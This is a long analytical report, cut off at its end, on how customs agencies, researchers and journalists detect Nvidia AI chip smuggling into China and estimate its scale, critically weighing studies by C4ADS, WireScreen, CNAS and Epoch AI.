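A shipment with a score of 0.5 gets the maximum weight of 1, and one with a score of 0 or 1 gets 0.1. The program gives extra weight to shipments that could bring in more revenue, and picks shipments that differ from each other so that officers don't open many near-identical ones. In simulations on several years of import records from three African countries, the mixed strategy collected less revenue at first but eventually did better than always opening the highest-scoring shipments.

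*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for insurance claims. If investigators always take the claims with the highest predicted risk, their estimate of what fraud looks like may never become accurate, however many claims they investigate. The paper proposes selecting claims at random, with probability proportional to their risk score. A claim with a score of 0.6 would then be six times as likely to be investigated as one with a score of 0.1, but the low-scoring claim would still have some chance.

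Many customs offices already inspect a few shipments at random. This works for duty fraud, where a thousand random inspections at a 2 percent fraud rate produce about 20 new examples. If only one shipment in 10,000 is illicit, a thousand random inspections would have about a 10 percent chance of finding any. At that rate, a customs service could not learn what chip smuggling looks like from random inspections at any reasonable cost. Its labels would have to come from tips, investigations and seizures, which are few and represent only the smugglers who got caught.

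The IBS Data Science Group, the South Korean team that helped develop DATE, has since proposed a way for countries with little data to use knowledge from other countries. This could help countries with few seizures, though patterns found at one port may not hold at another.

### Looking for unusual shipments instead

When there are too few confirmed cases to train a model, a program can look for declarations that differ from normal trade. *Detecting Suspicious Timber Trades* describes a system for detecting illegal logging, where conservation groups had large shipment databases but no confirmed illegal shipments. The model learns which values usually occur together, such as a type of wood, a port and a buyer, by practicing telling real combinations from ones the researchers invented. It then flags real shipments that look like the invented ones.

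Two papers from 2025 look for unusual prices in UN Comtrade, a database of government trade figures. One of them, *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025), looked for plastic waste declared as more valuable plastic. The sign was a rising volume at a falling unit price. A random forest flagged high-risk groups of products with 89 percent precision and 92 percent recall (the share of the target cases it found). The scores apply to groups of products, and Comtrade contains no inspection results, so the 89 percent doesn't mean that officers would find waste in 89 of 100 flagged containers. Bin Ramli also compared the flags with records of individual firms.

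*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies similar methods to 100,000 records of trade in refrigerants and related chemicals. Its program compares each price per kilogram with others under the same HS code, flags vague descriptions such as "mixtures", and combines these signs into one score. It found 1,351 unusual prices and referred 1,288 of them for customs review. The paper reports that vague descriptions and high values were the strongest predictors of risk, but the model behind that finding was trained to predict the program's own score. The finding therefore shows what drives the score and is not evidence that the flagged trade was illegal.

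Both approaches would have trouble with AI servers. A company's first order is unusual by definition, and in 2025 thousands of honest buyers were placing one. A smuggler can also make a price look normal by changing the description. A $400,000 server weighing, say, 130 kilograms is worth about $3,100 per kilogram. Declared as $20,000 of electrical components, it comes to about $154 per kilogram, which is normal for such goods.

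### Rare offences and false alarms

Even a good score produces mostly false alarms when the offence is rare. The result depends on the base rate, the share of all shipments that really are illicit, as well as on the quality of the program. Suppose a country handles 10 million shipments a year, of which one in 10,000 is illicit, and a program catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the innocent ones:

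illicit shipments = 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

caught = 90% of 1,000 = 900

false alarms = 1% of 9,999,000 = 99,990

share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 99,990) = 0.9%

If opening a shipment takes two hours, officers would spend about 200,000 hours finding 900 offences. They would also delay almost 100,000 honest traders.

The same arithmetic shows that results from duty fraud carry over poorly to export controls. In the 2017 Nigerian test, DATE caught 41 percent of the fraud and, by the published figures, wrongly flagged only about 0.075 percent of honest shipments. With those two rates and one illicit shipment in 10,000, it would catch about 413 of the 1,000 illicit shipments and raise about 7,500 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 92.7 percent to about 5 percent because illicit shipments would be more than 200 times rarer than fraud was in the test.

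Investigators can do better by searching a smaller group with a higher base rate. Suppose trade statistics, a tip and the HS codes for servers narrow the search to 20,000 shipments on a few suspicious routes, and 200 of these are illicit. A program with the original 90 percent detection rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate would catch 180 and raise 198 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be right. The mirror statistics described earlier are one way to narrow the search.

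A second check on the flagged shipments also helps if it makes different mistakes. If a second test had the same error rates and were fully independent, it would leave 810 of the 900 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be right. Two models that read the same declaration are far from independent, because the same false description can mislead both. Information about the buyer comes from a different source, so a check based on it is less likely to repeat the first test's mistakes.

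### Screening the buyer

US exporters have to know whom they are selling to, and most begin by comparing the buyer's name with government lists. In *2026 Export Control Priorities*, Power (2026) puts the number of restricted parties on the main US lists at more than 40,000 and argues that checking the lists is no longer enough, because companies have been prosecuted over customers that were on no list. Power writes for Sayari, which sells screening software, and so has an interest in that argument. For AI chips, though, the rules themselves make list checks insufficient, because whether a shipment needs a licence can depend on a company's ultimate parent.

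Entity resolution means deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person or company. A buyer might appear in Chinese characters in a mainland register, in two English spellings on shipping papers and under an abbreviation on an invoice. Software first puts names, addresses and phone numbers into a standard form. It then compares only records that have something in common, such as a postcode or part of a name, because a million records make about 500 billion pairs and comparing them all is impractical.

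Record linkage estimates how likely two records are to describe the same company by weighing the details they share. Suppose records of the same company share a phone number 80 percent of the time, and records of different companies share one once in 100,000 times. A shared number then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.8 ÷ 0.00001, or 80,000. A shared city, found in 95 percent of true matches and 5 percent of other pairs, multiplies them by only 19. If the initial odds were one to a million, the two clues together raise them to about 1.5 to one, a probability of 60 percent. In practice the probability would be lower, because companies with the same phone number are usually in the same city, so the city adds little evidence.

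One badly chosen weight causes many errors. Thousands of unrelated companies may use the address of the agent who registered them, so sharing that address is almost no evidence that they are connected. If the program treats it as strong evidence, it will link honest firms to any smuggler registered there. A person should check the records before an exporter refuses a customer because of such a link.

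Shared details can also link companies that are legally separate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, gives an example in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* (late 2022). Software could detect that a supposed tractor manufacturer in Eastern Europe has the same phone number as a company that supplies engines to the Russian military.

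In an ownership graph, each company or person is a point, and each shareholding is a link labelled with a percentage. To find the ultimate parent, a program follows the links upwards. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Hong Kong firm, which owns all of a Singapore firm, which owns 70 percent of a Malaysian buyer. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 42 percent of the buyer, but it controls the buyer because it holds a majority at every step. Someone has to specify which calculation the rule requires, and lawyers can disagree about that when a shareholder's voting rights or board seats are out of proportion to its stake.

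Software can quickly follow ownership links between companies, but finding those links is harder because some registers don't publish shareholders and an owner can put shares in a relative's or an employee's name. Sayari claims more than 10.6 billion records from over 250 jurisdictions, but they don't help if the true owner appears in none of them. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries could sometimes set up a shell company within days, while uncovering its illegal activity could take years.

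### Import screening, export screening and the US agencies

Customs services have good reasons to put most of their effort into imports. Imports bring in revenue, the importer is a local company that the authorities can fine, and an inspection can show on the spot whether the goods match the declaration. If an officer finds televisions in a box declared as computer monitors, that result can be used as a label for training a risk model.

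An outgoing AI server may match its papers exactly and still be diverted later. If Gigabyte's account of its permits is right, the rack it sent to Malaysia in late 2025 would have passed inspection, because the offence came later, when someone moved it on to Shanghai. A model that scores exports for this risk needs training data on whether each server was still at the buyer's site six months later, which a port inspection cannot provide. Software at the port can catch false descriptions, as in the Malaysian seizures, but it is much weaker against buyers who lie about what they will do with a server.

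The United States also has no declaration of its own for the many servers that go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian customer.

US Customs and Border Protection has long used its Automated Targeting System to compare cargo data with rules and intelligence and pick out shipments for officers to examine. The system covers both exports and imports, but the agency's newer purchases are for imports. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement* describes a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, whose commercial tools capture product details that a normal import filing leaves out. The agency has also worked since 2023 with Altana, a supply-chain software company, to identify goods that may involve forced labour. An appropriations bill signed in June gives the agency about $3.5 billion for technology and enforcement.

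Customs recovered about $35 billion in fiscal 2025 by adjusting importers' tariff bills, up from $667.6 million the year before. Little of the increase should be credited to software, because the government raised tariffs steeply in the same period, which made every error more expensive.

The most ambitious plan, which also concerns imports, is an AI system for US Customs called "Detective Border". It will analyse shipment data, routing histories and product classifications, according to Cooley's *White House Targets Trade Fraud With AI* (2026). The White House trade office announced the system on 13 August 2026 in a report accusing more than 40 countries, by International Trade Insights' (2026) count, of helping Chinese goods avoid US tariffs by sending them through a third country.

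Accounts differ on whether the system is in use yet. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) describes a system still in development, despite its headline, and Cooley described it the same way three weeks later. Levinson, in *White House Targets Tariff-Dodging Transshipment With Heightened Enforcement*, writes that Customs "is deploying" it. The system is probably unfinished, since more accounts describe it that way, including one from September. The government has published no test results.

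Nobody knows the base rate for this kind of fraud either. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) reviews five estimates, which run from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year depending on the method and definition. It also acknowledges that some of the change in trade routes reflects legitimate investment and sourcing. New factories and smuggling both increase trade with Malaysia, so a system that scores routes for tariff evasion would have the same difficulty telling them apart. It might still help against chip diversion if Customs applied its routing analysis to exports, but the White House has presented it as a tariff tool.

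BIS began with much weaker tools. In 2022, current and former staff told CSIS that the main government databases for tracking trade could do only a fraction of what staff needed and crashed routinely. Analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. CSIS estimated that modern software could make them five to ten times as productive, and proposed spending about $25 million a year on it for five years.

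There is some evidence of change since then. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up a joint Disruptive Technology Strike Force and promised to use advanced data analytics in its investigations. The $44 million rise in BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal 2026 almost equals the combined yearly total that CSIS had recommended for software, agents and office space. Neither fact shows what software analysts now use, so CSIS's description, though good evidence for 2022, is weak evidence for 2026. Companies such as Sayari and Altana sell much of the missing software, so BIS would not have to build it from scratch.

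Better software would also add to the backlog of companies waiting for a visit from BIS agents. CSIS found that BIS analysts, even with tools as basic as spreadsheets and search engines, were already identifying more suspicious companies than the agents had time to visit.

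## Tracing smuggling networks through public records

Researchers and journalists also look for suspicious companies by searching for the same company in more than one document that anyone can read or buy, chiefly purchase notices, shipment records and company registers. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), published in September, uses all three. C4ADS, the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, is a Washington nonprofit that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, gets most of its money from the US government.

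### Chinese purchase notices

Chinese universities, state institutes and military units publish many of their purchases online. A tender describes what the buyer wants, and an award notice names the winning bidder and usually the price. Buyers have little legal reason to leave out the model number, because buying an Nvidia chip is not a crime in China.

C4ADS reviewed contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth 11,942,350 yuan ($1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip). The buyers were universities and research institutes in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming and other cities. The chips were often single lines in large orders for many products, so investigators have to read the item lists, not just the contract titles.

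After finding a chip, C4ADS looked into the seller and the buyer. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a C4ADS fact sheet from the same investigation, describes a contract for four A100s awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, and exporting it to China has required a licence since October 2022. C4ADS found in corporate records that the supplier belonged to Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate with state links. In June 2026 the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. C4ADS counts purchases like this as a way around the controls. This is reasonable, but the published details don't include the date the chips entered China, and a reseller could have bought them before the ban.

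The fact sheet's other examples are weaker. Peking University's Health Science Centre bought export-controlled networking equipment rather than AI chips. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, but C4ADS gives no chip model. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 cards, but C4ADS marks that tender as not yet awarded.

C4ADS also had to decide what counts as a military connection. It notes that Shanghai Maritime University has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. The chips' stated purpose was to control a container terminal remotely. The connection is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that anyone would use the chips for military work.

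For a 2024 New York Times article, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 purchase documents for restricted chips and servers that would contain them, and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a specific chip model. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, also traced 374 supplier firms, from large listed distributors to shell companies with a single employee.

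The A100 appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other model, but the records begin in 2019, so that total includes purchases from before the October 2022 controls. The 58 records naming the H100 are better evidence of evasion. Nvidia began shipping the H100 at about the time the controls started, so these chips are unlikely to be stock from before the controls.

A tender for an H100 shows only that somebody wanted one. WireScreen found failed tenders and supplier shortages. Thubron adds in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that some notices listed specifications instead of a model, so the analyst had to work out which chip fitted. A supplier could have met some of those specifications with a different chip.

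In 2024, Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that ten Chinese organisations had acquired advanced Nvidia chips in servers after the United States tightened its export rules. The sellers were 11 little-known Chinese retailers. Reuters could not establish whether the retailers had used stock bought before the change, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*. Nvidia said the products had been exported and widely available before the restrictions.

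Earlier in 2026, Bloomberg found that at least seven universities with military links were seeking Nvidia's H200 chips but could not tell whether any had gained access to them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. One was Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001. In November, Reuters reported, based on 26 procurement and corporate records, that the university's management school had bought two H200s from a local company. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* notes that the United States normally denies licences for sales to such institutions. The purchase is therefore hard to explain as a lawful export, though it involved only two chips.

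### Shipment records

Commercial databases hold customs records from some countries that name the traders, unlike the monthly totals that governments publish. An investigator can search the goods descriptions for chip names, list the senders and recipients, and look for companies that import restricted chips and later export similar goods to Hong Kong or mainland China.

C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments in such data that went on to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 on average. Tom's Hardware reports that two Hong Kong companies, Profit New and ELB International, were the main recipients, and that Profit New handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If the total includes that day's chips, they make up about 65 percent of it, so the average is a poor guide to the value of a typical shipment.

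C4ADS also drew on irregularities in the paperwork. Some high-value shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and some declared values were suspiciously round numbers. Part of the route could be innocent, because Vietnam has chip-testing facilities and chips may make several trips between factories before sale. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing looks the same in the records as one on its way to a smuggler. The next shipment, to a trading company in Hong Kong, is better evidence of smuggling.

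All Eyes on Wagner, a project of the investigative group INPACT, had used a similar method in 2025 on only six shipments, worth $642,060. In two of them, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent ELB International 8 A100s in July 2024 and 16 in October. Starting from the sender's name, INPACT found that an electronics trade association linked it to the website of a Chinese group, Etron Global. A press article described ELB as a procurement subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, a company listed in Shanghai, and Suzhou Etron's website had the same page as Etron Global's. INPACT concluded from these links that a Chinese manufacturer was using its foreign offices to bring in restricted chips.

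The evidence for common ownership is fairly good, since the press article and the matching websites support each other. INPACT didn't publish a share register for ELB, which would have settled the question. ELB appears in both the C4ADS and INPACT investigations, but both groups may have searched the same customs data, so the two findings may not be independent.

INPACT learned less about two consignments that a logistics company sent from Malaysia in February and March 2025, and it could not identify the supplier. One was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", which doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. INPACT suggests the label was a deliberate disguise, but a clerk's mistake would produce the same label, and someone hiding an H100 would more naturally leave out its name. The other was labelled "A100 GPU baseboard", which leaves the number of chips uncertain.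 INPACT takes it to mean one card, but Nvidia uses "baseboard" for a circuit board that carries four or eight GPUs.

The buyer was a company in Chengdu's high-tech zone that INPACT could not find. INPACT suggests that a Huawei computing centre in the city might benefit from the chips. Its only evidence is that the buyer's address is in a zone with many AI businesses, which isn't enough to connect Huawei to the shipment.

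### Who owns Megaspeed

C4ADS wanted to know who was behind the Singapore company Megaspeed. Singapore's company register gives much of the history. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its previous owner was a Chinese gaming firm. A company bearing the name of Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman, then held the shares while she was managing director. In November 2023 Swiftdata, a Singapore company set up only weeks earlier, became the sole owner.

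Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director, but C4ADS calls the ultimate ownership "unresolved". It suspects that Huang still has influence, because a 2025 conference identified her as Megaspeed's chairwoman and because she is a director of a Hong Kong company that bought equipment from Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Neither fact establishes ownership, since the conference may have used an old title and a director of a customer need not control the supplier. In its summary, C4ADS says only that the owners "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

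Accounts in the register show that Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and that its liabilities rose by nearly as much, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The company had therefore received almost $3 billion in loans or other credit. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged in May 2026 that the money came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

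The Straits Times checked that allegation against corporate records in two countries, and The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports the results. In June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment and other property as security to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company whose filings name Alibaba as its ultimate holding company. The pledge confirms a financial arrangement between the two groups, but the reported records don't show how much money changed hands, so they don't confirm the alleged billions.

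### Online marketplaces

Investigators can also look for chips on online marketplaces. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Many had photographs. Where sellers stated their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for listings of separate cards.

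CNAS calls these figures "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may advertise the same goods, and a seller can post someone else's photograph. If three brokers each offer the same 1,200 chips, a simple count gives 3,600. Software can remove some duplicates by finding copied photographs and repeated phone numbers, but it can't tell whether a seller has the chips.

Reporters investigating chip smuggling spent three weeks in Shenzhen, Hong Kong, Taipei and other cities meeting suppliers and middlemen, according to their Online Journalism Awards entry. CNAS counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, partly from interviews with sellers. One seller reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Reporters can ask to see goods and invoices, but sellers have reason to exaggerate their stock. Their customers also usually stay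 anonymous, while purchase notices name the buyer.

### What the records leave out

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the flow. The procurement search covered about six months, and C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It also argues that if any such cases appear in open records, there must be more that don't.

The argument that procurement records undercount smuggled chips is convincing. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and they buy far more chips than universities. Kathimerini's *Η Κίνα απέκτησε πρόσβαση σε προηγμένα τσιπ της Nvidia* notes that the databases Reuters used in 2024 covered only a fraction of purchases even by state buyers. The undercount could be large, since Epoch AI describes a single US indictment that accuses several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, nearly 1,500 times C4ADS's procurement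 total.

Other errors inflate the count. A buyer may cancel an order, or a reseller may fill it from old stock, so 56 isn't a strict minimum for smuggled chips either. These errors matter when judging a particular purchase, but they are far too small to change the conclusion that most of the trade is missing from the records.

Renting computing power leaves even less evidence. Northwestern Polytechnical University signed five contracts in 2026 to use servers with H200s and other Nvidia chips. WireScreen found a 20-million-yuan agreement under which a Chinese military logistics force rents processor time from a commercial provider. The military uses the provider's servers over a network, so customs records no shipment to the military. An investigator who finds the rental contract still has to establish how the provider got its chips.

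### Reading the documents with language models

Language models could do much of the reading in these investigations by translating notices, extracting model numbers and prices, and suggesting which records refer to the same company. Neither the C4ADS summary and fact sheet nor WireScreen's announcement mentions using a language model or gives error rates for any software.

A model could save a lot of time even with a fairly high error rate. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 notices contain restricted chips, and that a model finds 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It would flag 190 real cases and 499 false ones. At five minutes each, a person could check all 689 in about 57 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the whole collection. This check would not find the ten cases the model missed.

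Using the model's answers without checking them would be much riskier, because errors build up from one step to the next. If the model identifies the chip, the supplier and the parent company each correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right in about 86 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so about one published claim in seven would contain a mistake.

Ordinary code can easily catch some mistakes. Chinese notices often state prices in units of 10,000 yuan, so a model that misses the unit would record a 200,000-yuan chip as costing 20 yuan, which a simple minimum-price check would flag. Confusing a tender with an award is harder to spot because both name the same buyer and goods. A fair test would use notices that Chinese-speaking analysts had already read and would measure each kind of error separately. Good results on English invoices would be weak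 evidence that a model reads Chinese notices accurately.

### Naming the wrong company

Swiftdata's registered address shows how a correct match can lead to a false accusation. When a Straits Times reporter visited in November 2026, an interior design firm was using the unit. The firm's co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. He believes somebody used his address without his knowledge. The firm and Swiftdata also have the same company secretary, so entity resolution software that gave these shared details too much weight might place the firm in Megaspeed's network.

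Personal names are also hard to match. The director's name Yuan Qian in Apex's filings matches the Chinese name of a former Alibaba executive, but The Straits Times said it had not confirmed they were the same person. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters. Chinese companies have an official registration code, which avoids the problem inside China, and WireScreen uses it to trace ownership. Hong Kong and Singapore issue their own numbers, so an investigator following a company across the border usually has to rely on names and addresses again.

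Sources can also disagree about who owns a well-documented company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* calls the Chinese server maker Inspur the parent of Aivres, a California company that buys Nvidia's chips. Asia Times reports that Inspur has a 33 percent stake and quotes a columnist who says Aivres is now a sister company of Inspur's listed unit. The difference matters for the ultimate-parent test in the US licence rules. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List.

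Claims can also become stronger as others repeat them. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware, summarising C4ADS, wrote that $4.6 billion worth of chips had gone to China, which would mean that every server Megaspeed bought was smuggled.

Investigators reduce these risks by saying exactly what a record proves and by asking the companies for comment. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's public list of Chinese partners with procurement records and found at least 23 that had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List or with military links. It stated that an award doesn't show delivery and that the deals may not all have included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company can join its partner network and that members don't necessarily receive products. Only two of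 the suppliers responded to requests for comment.

Asking the companies involved can change how a link found in public records is interpreted. CBS News linked a businessman facing smuggling charges, which he denies, to the server maker 2CRSi, whose website listed his company as an authorised partner. 2CRSi told its shareholders that prosecutors had subpoenaed it about a customer it had reported to the authorities.

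## Estimating the total number of smuggled chips

Public records miss most of the trade, so officials need an estimate that includes undetected chips to judge how well the controls work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. If the true number were 1.6 million, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

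The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the report, calculated the total in two ways. One starts from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains (diversion), and the other starts from the sellers who offer smuggled chips inside China (resale). Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

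### Starting from the alleged cases

Juniewicz listed twelve cases from indictments and news reports, with a total of about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. The second number is larger because many of the chips are B200s, a newer Nvidia model with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. For Megaspeed, she subtracted the 86,000 chips that Nvidia had catalogued at its sites from the 136,000 it had imported, and assumed that 80 percent of the missing 50,000 were B200s:

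40,000 × 2.5 + 10,000 × 1 = 110,000 H100e

Her table lists 111,000. The allegations about Megaspeed and about employees of the server maker Super Micro (141,000 H100e) make up 89 percent of the total. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch therefore gives each case its own range. It counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then multiplies everything by a factor for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100e, Megaspeed 55,000 and the ten other cases 30,000. They total 191,000, or about 153,000 after the 80 percent factor.

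The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which Epoch puts at about 25 percent:

total = 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000 H100e

Epoch's published median for this side is lower, about 530,000, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This is probably because Epoch discounts the smaller cases, which the hand calculation counts in full.

### The share that investigators detect

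Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch used detection rates of about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud as guides. It prefers these to rates for drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in old invoices, even if customs officers missed them.

With the same 153,000 H100e of discounted cases, the total changes as follows:

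| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest, even though both are based on the same evidence. The uncertainty is also larger on the high side, since lowering the rate from 25 to 10 percent adds about 918,000 H100e, while raising it to 80 percent removes about 421,000.

Epoch's page gives two different 90 percent ranges for this rate, 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The note's range better fits its stated median of 24.5 percent. For some other inputs, Epoch uses a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. That formula gives 24.5 percent for the note's range and 28.3 percent for the main text's. The 80 percent figure may therefore be an error, although Epoch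 repeats it in its conclusion and the detection rate could follow a different distribution. The choice affects only the low end of the total, since both ranges start at 10 percent.

A detection rate from tax or fraud research may also measure the share of schemes that investigators find, which can differ greatly from the share of chips. Suppose there are ten schemes, two with 100,000 chips each and eight with 5,000 each. If investigators find only the two large ones, they have detected 20 percent of the schemes but 83 percent of the chips. Dividing the 200,000 detected chips by 20 percent would then give an estimate of one million, when the true total is 240,000. Two large cases dominate Epoch's list, so there is a real possibility of this error, which would make the estimate too high.

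A newly discovered case does not always justify a higher total. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that on 1 October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024. At $25,000 per H100, the price in two of Epoch's cases, that is about 12,000 H100e. Adding the case to the list, multiplying by 80 percent and dividing by the 25 percent detection rate would raise the total by about 38,000. But the arrest did not change how many chips had been smuggled. If the original total was right, the arrest should raise the estimated detection rate and leave the total unchanged. The total should rise only if the new case shows that there was more smuggling than analysts had thought.

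### Starting from the sellers in China

For the resale side, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, then divides by the share of smuggled chips that pass through such sellers. The ranges for the first two inputs come from CNAS. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them. CNAS allowed for roughly half to double the Journal's count, or 38 to 150 sellers. It estimated that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

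By the square-root rule, the medians are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips. Epoch's median for the share that passes through sellers is 82 percent:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips in 2024

(Without rounding the number of sellers, the result is 144,000; with exactly 75 it is 143,000.)

The sales figure is the weakest part of the estimate. The news reports CNAS collected gave a combined average of only about 200 chips per seller per year. CNAS used that as the bottom of its range because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so its median is nearly eight times the reported average. At 200 chips per seller, the same formula gives about 18,000 chips instead of 144,000. The marketplace listings CNAS collected offer a rough check. Multiplying the 57 server listings and 75 single-card listings by the average stocks that sellers stated gives 98,400 chips, which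 is closer to the higher figure, but some listings were probably fake.

Epoch's estimate that 82 percent of smuggled chips are sold through middlemen also relies on judgement. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise, and every diversion case known so far went through middlemen. But reporters can find a middleman who advertises much more easily than a company that arranges its own imports, so the known cases would all involve middlemen even if many buyers did without them. The effect on the total is modest. As the share rises from 57 to 96 percent, Epoch's 90 percent range, the 2024 estimate falls from about 207,000 chips to 123,000.

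For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports had counted sellers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States blocked the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in those months.

### Monte Carlo simulation

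Multiplying medians gives a single number. To get a range, all three groups used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. One run might draw 90 sellers, 800 chips each and a 75 percent share, which gives 96,000 chips. The next might draw 60 sellers, 5,000 chips each and a 90 percent share, which gives about 333,000. Values near the middle of each input's range are drawn more often than values near its ends. The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest 5 percent and the highest 5 percent of results.

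Epoch's published figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips rather than 144,000 for two reasons. Epoch's simulation gives sellers different volumes, and a few very large volumes raise the total. For example, if three sellers handle 200, 1,565 and 12,000 chips, the median is 1,565 but the average is almost 4,600. Epoch also combines its diversion and resale estimates in a way that raises the median estimate.

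In each run Epoch averages the two results, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging can raise the median and make extreme results rarer. For example, if each side is equally likely to produce 200,000, 600,000 or 1.8 million, both medians are 600,000. The equally weighted averages of the nine possible pairs, in thousands, are 200, 400, 400, 600, 1,000, 1,000, 1,200, 1,200 and 1,800. Their median is a million, and an average of 200,000 requires a low draw on both sides.

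The same two effects appear in Epoch's cumulative results, in a milder form:

| Calculation | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is probably too narrow. It starts higher than the interval for either separate estimate, which would be justified if their errors were independent, but the two estimates share some evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale list, and both estimates depend heavily on what reporters could find. A large operation that avoided sellers and reporters would be missing from both. Epoch also says the true total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, although its own simulation gives about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

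Software draws values from the ranges, multiplies them and sorts the results, and can repeat this within minutes when an input changes. Experts set the ranges and weights, choose which cases to include, and judge whether two reports describe the same chips. Epoch could not tell, for example, how many of the servers in the Financial Times report were also in the Super Micro indictment. Running more simulations reduces random variation in the estimate but cannot correct a wrong range.

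### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

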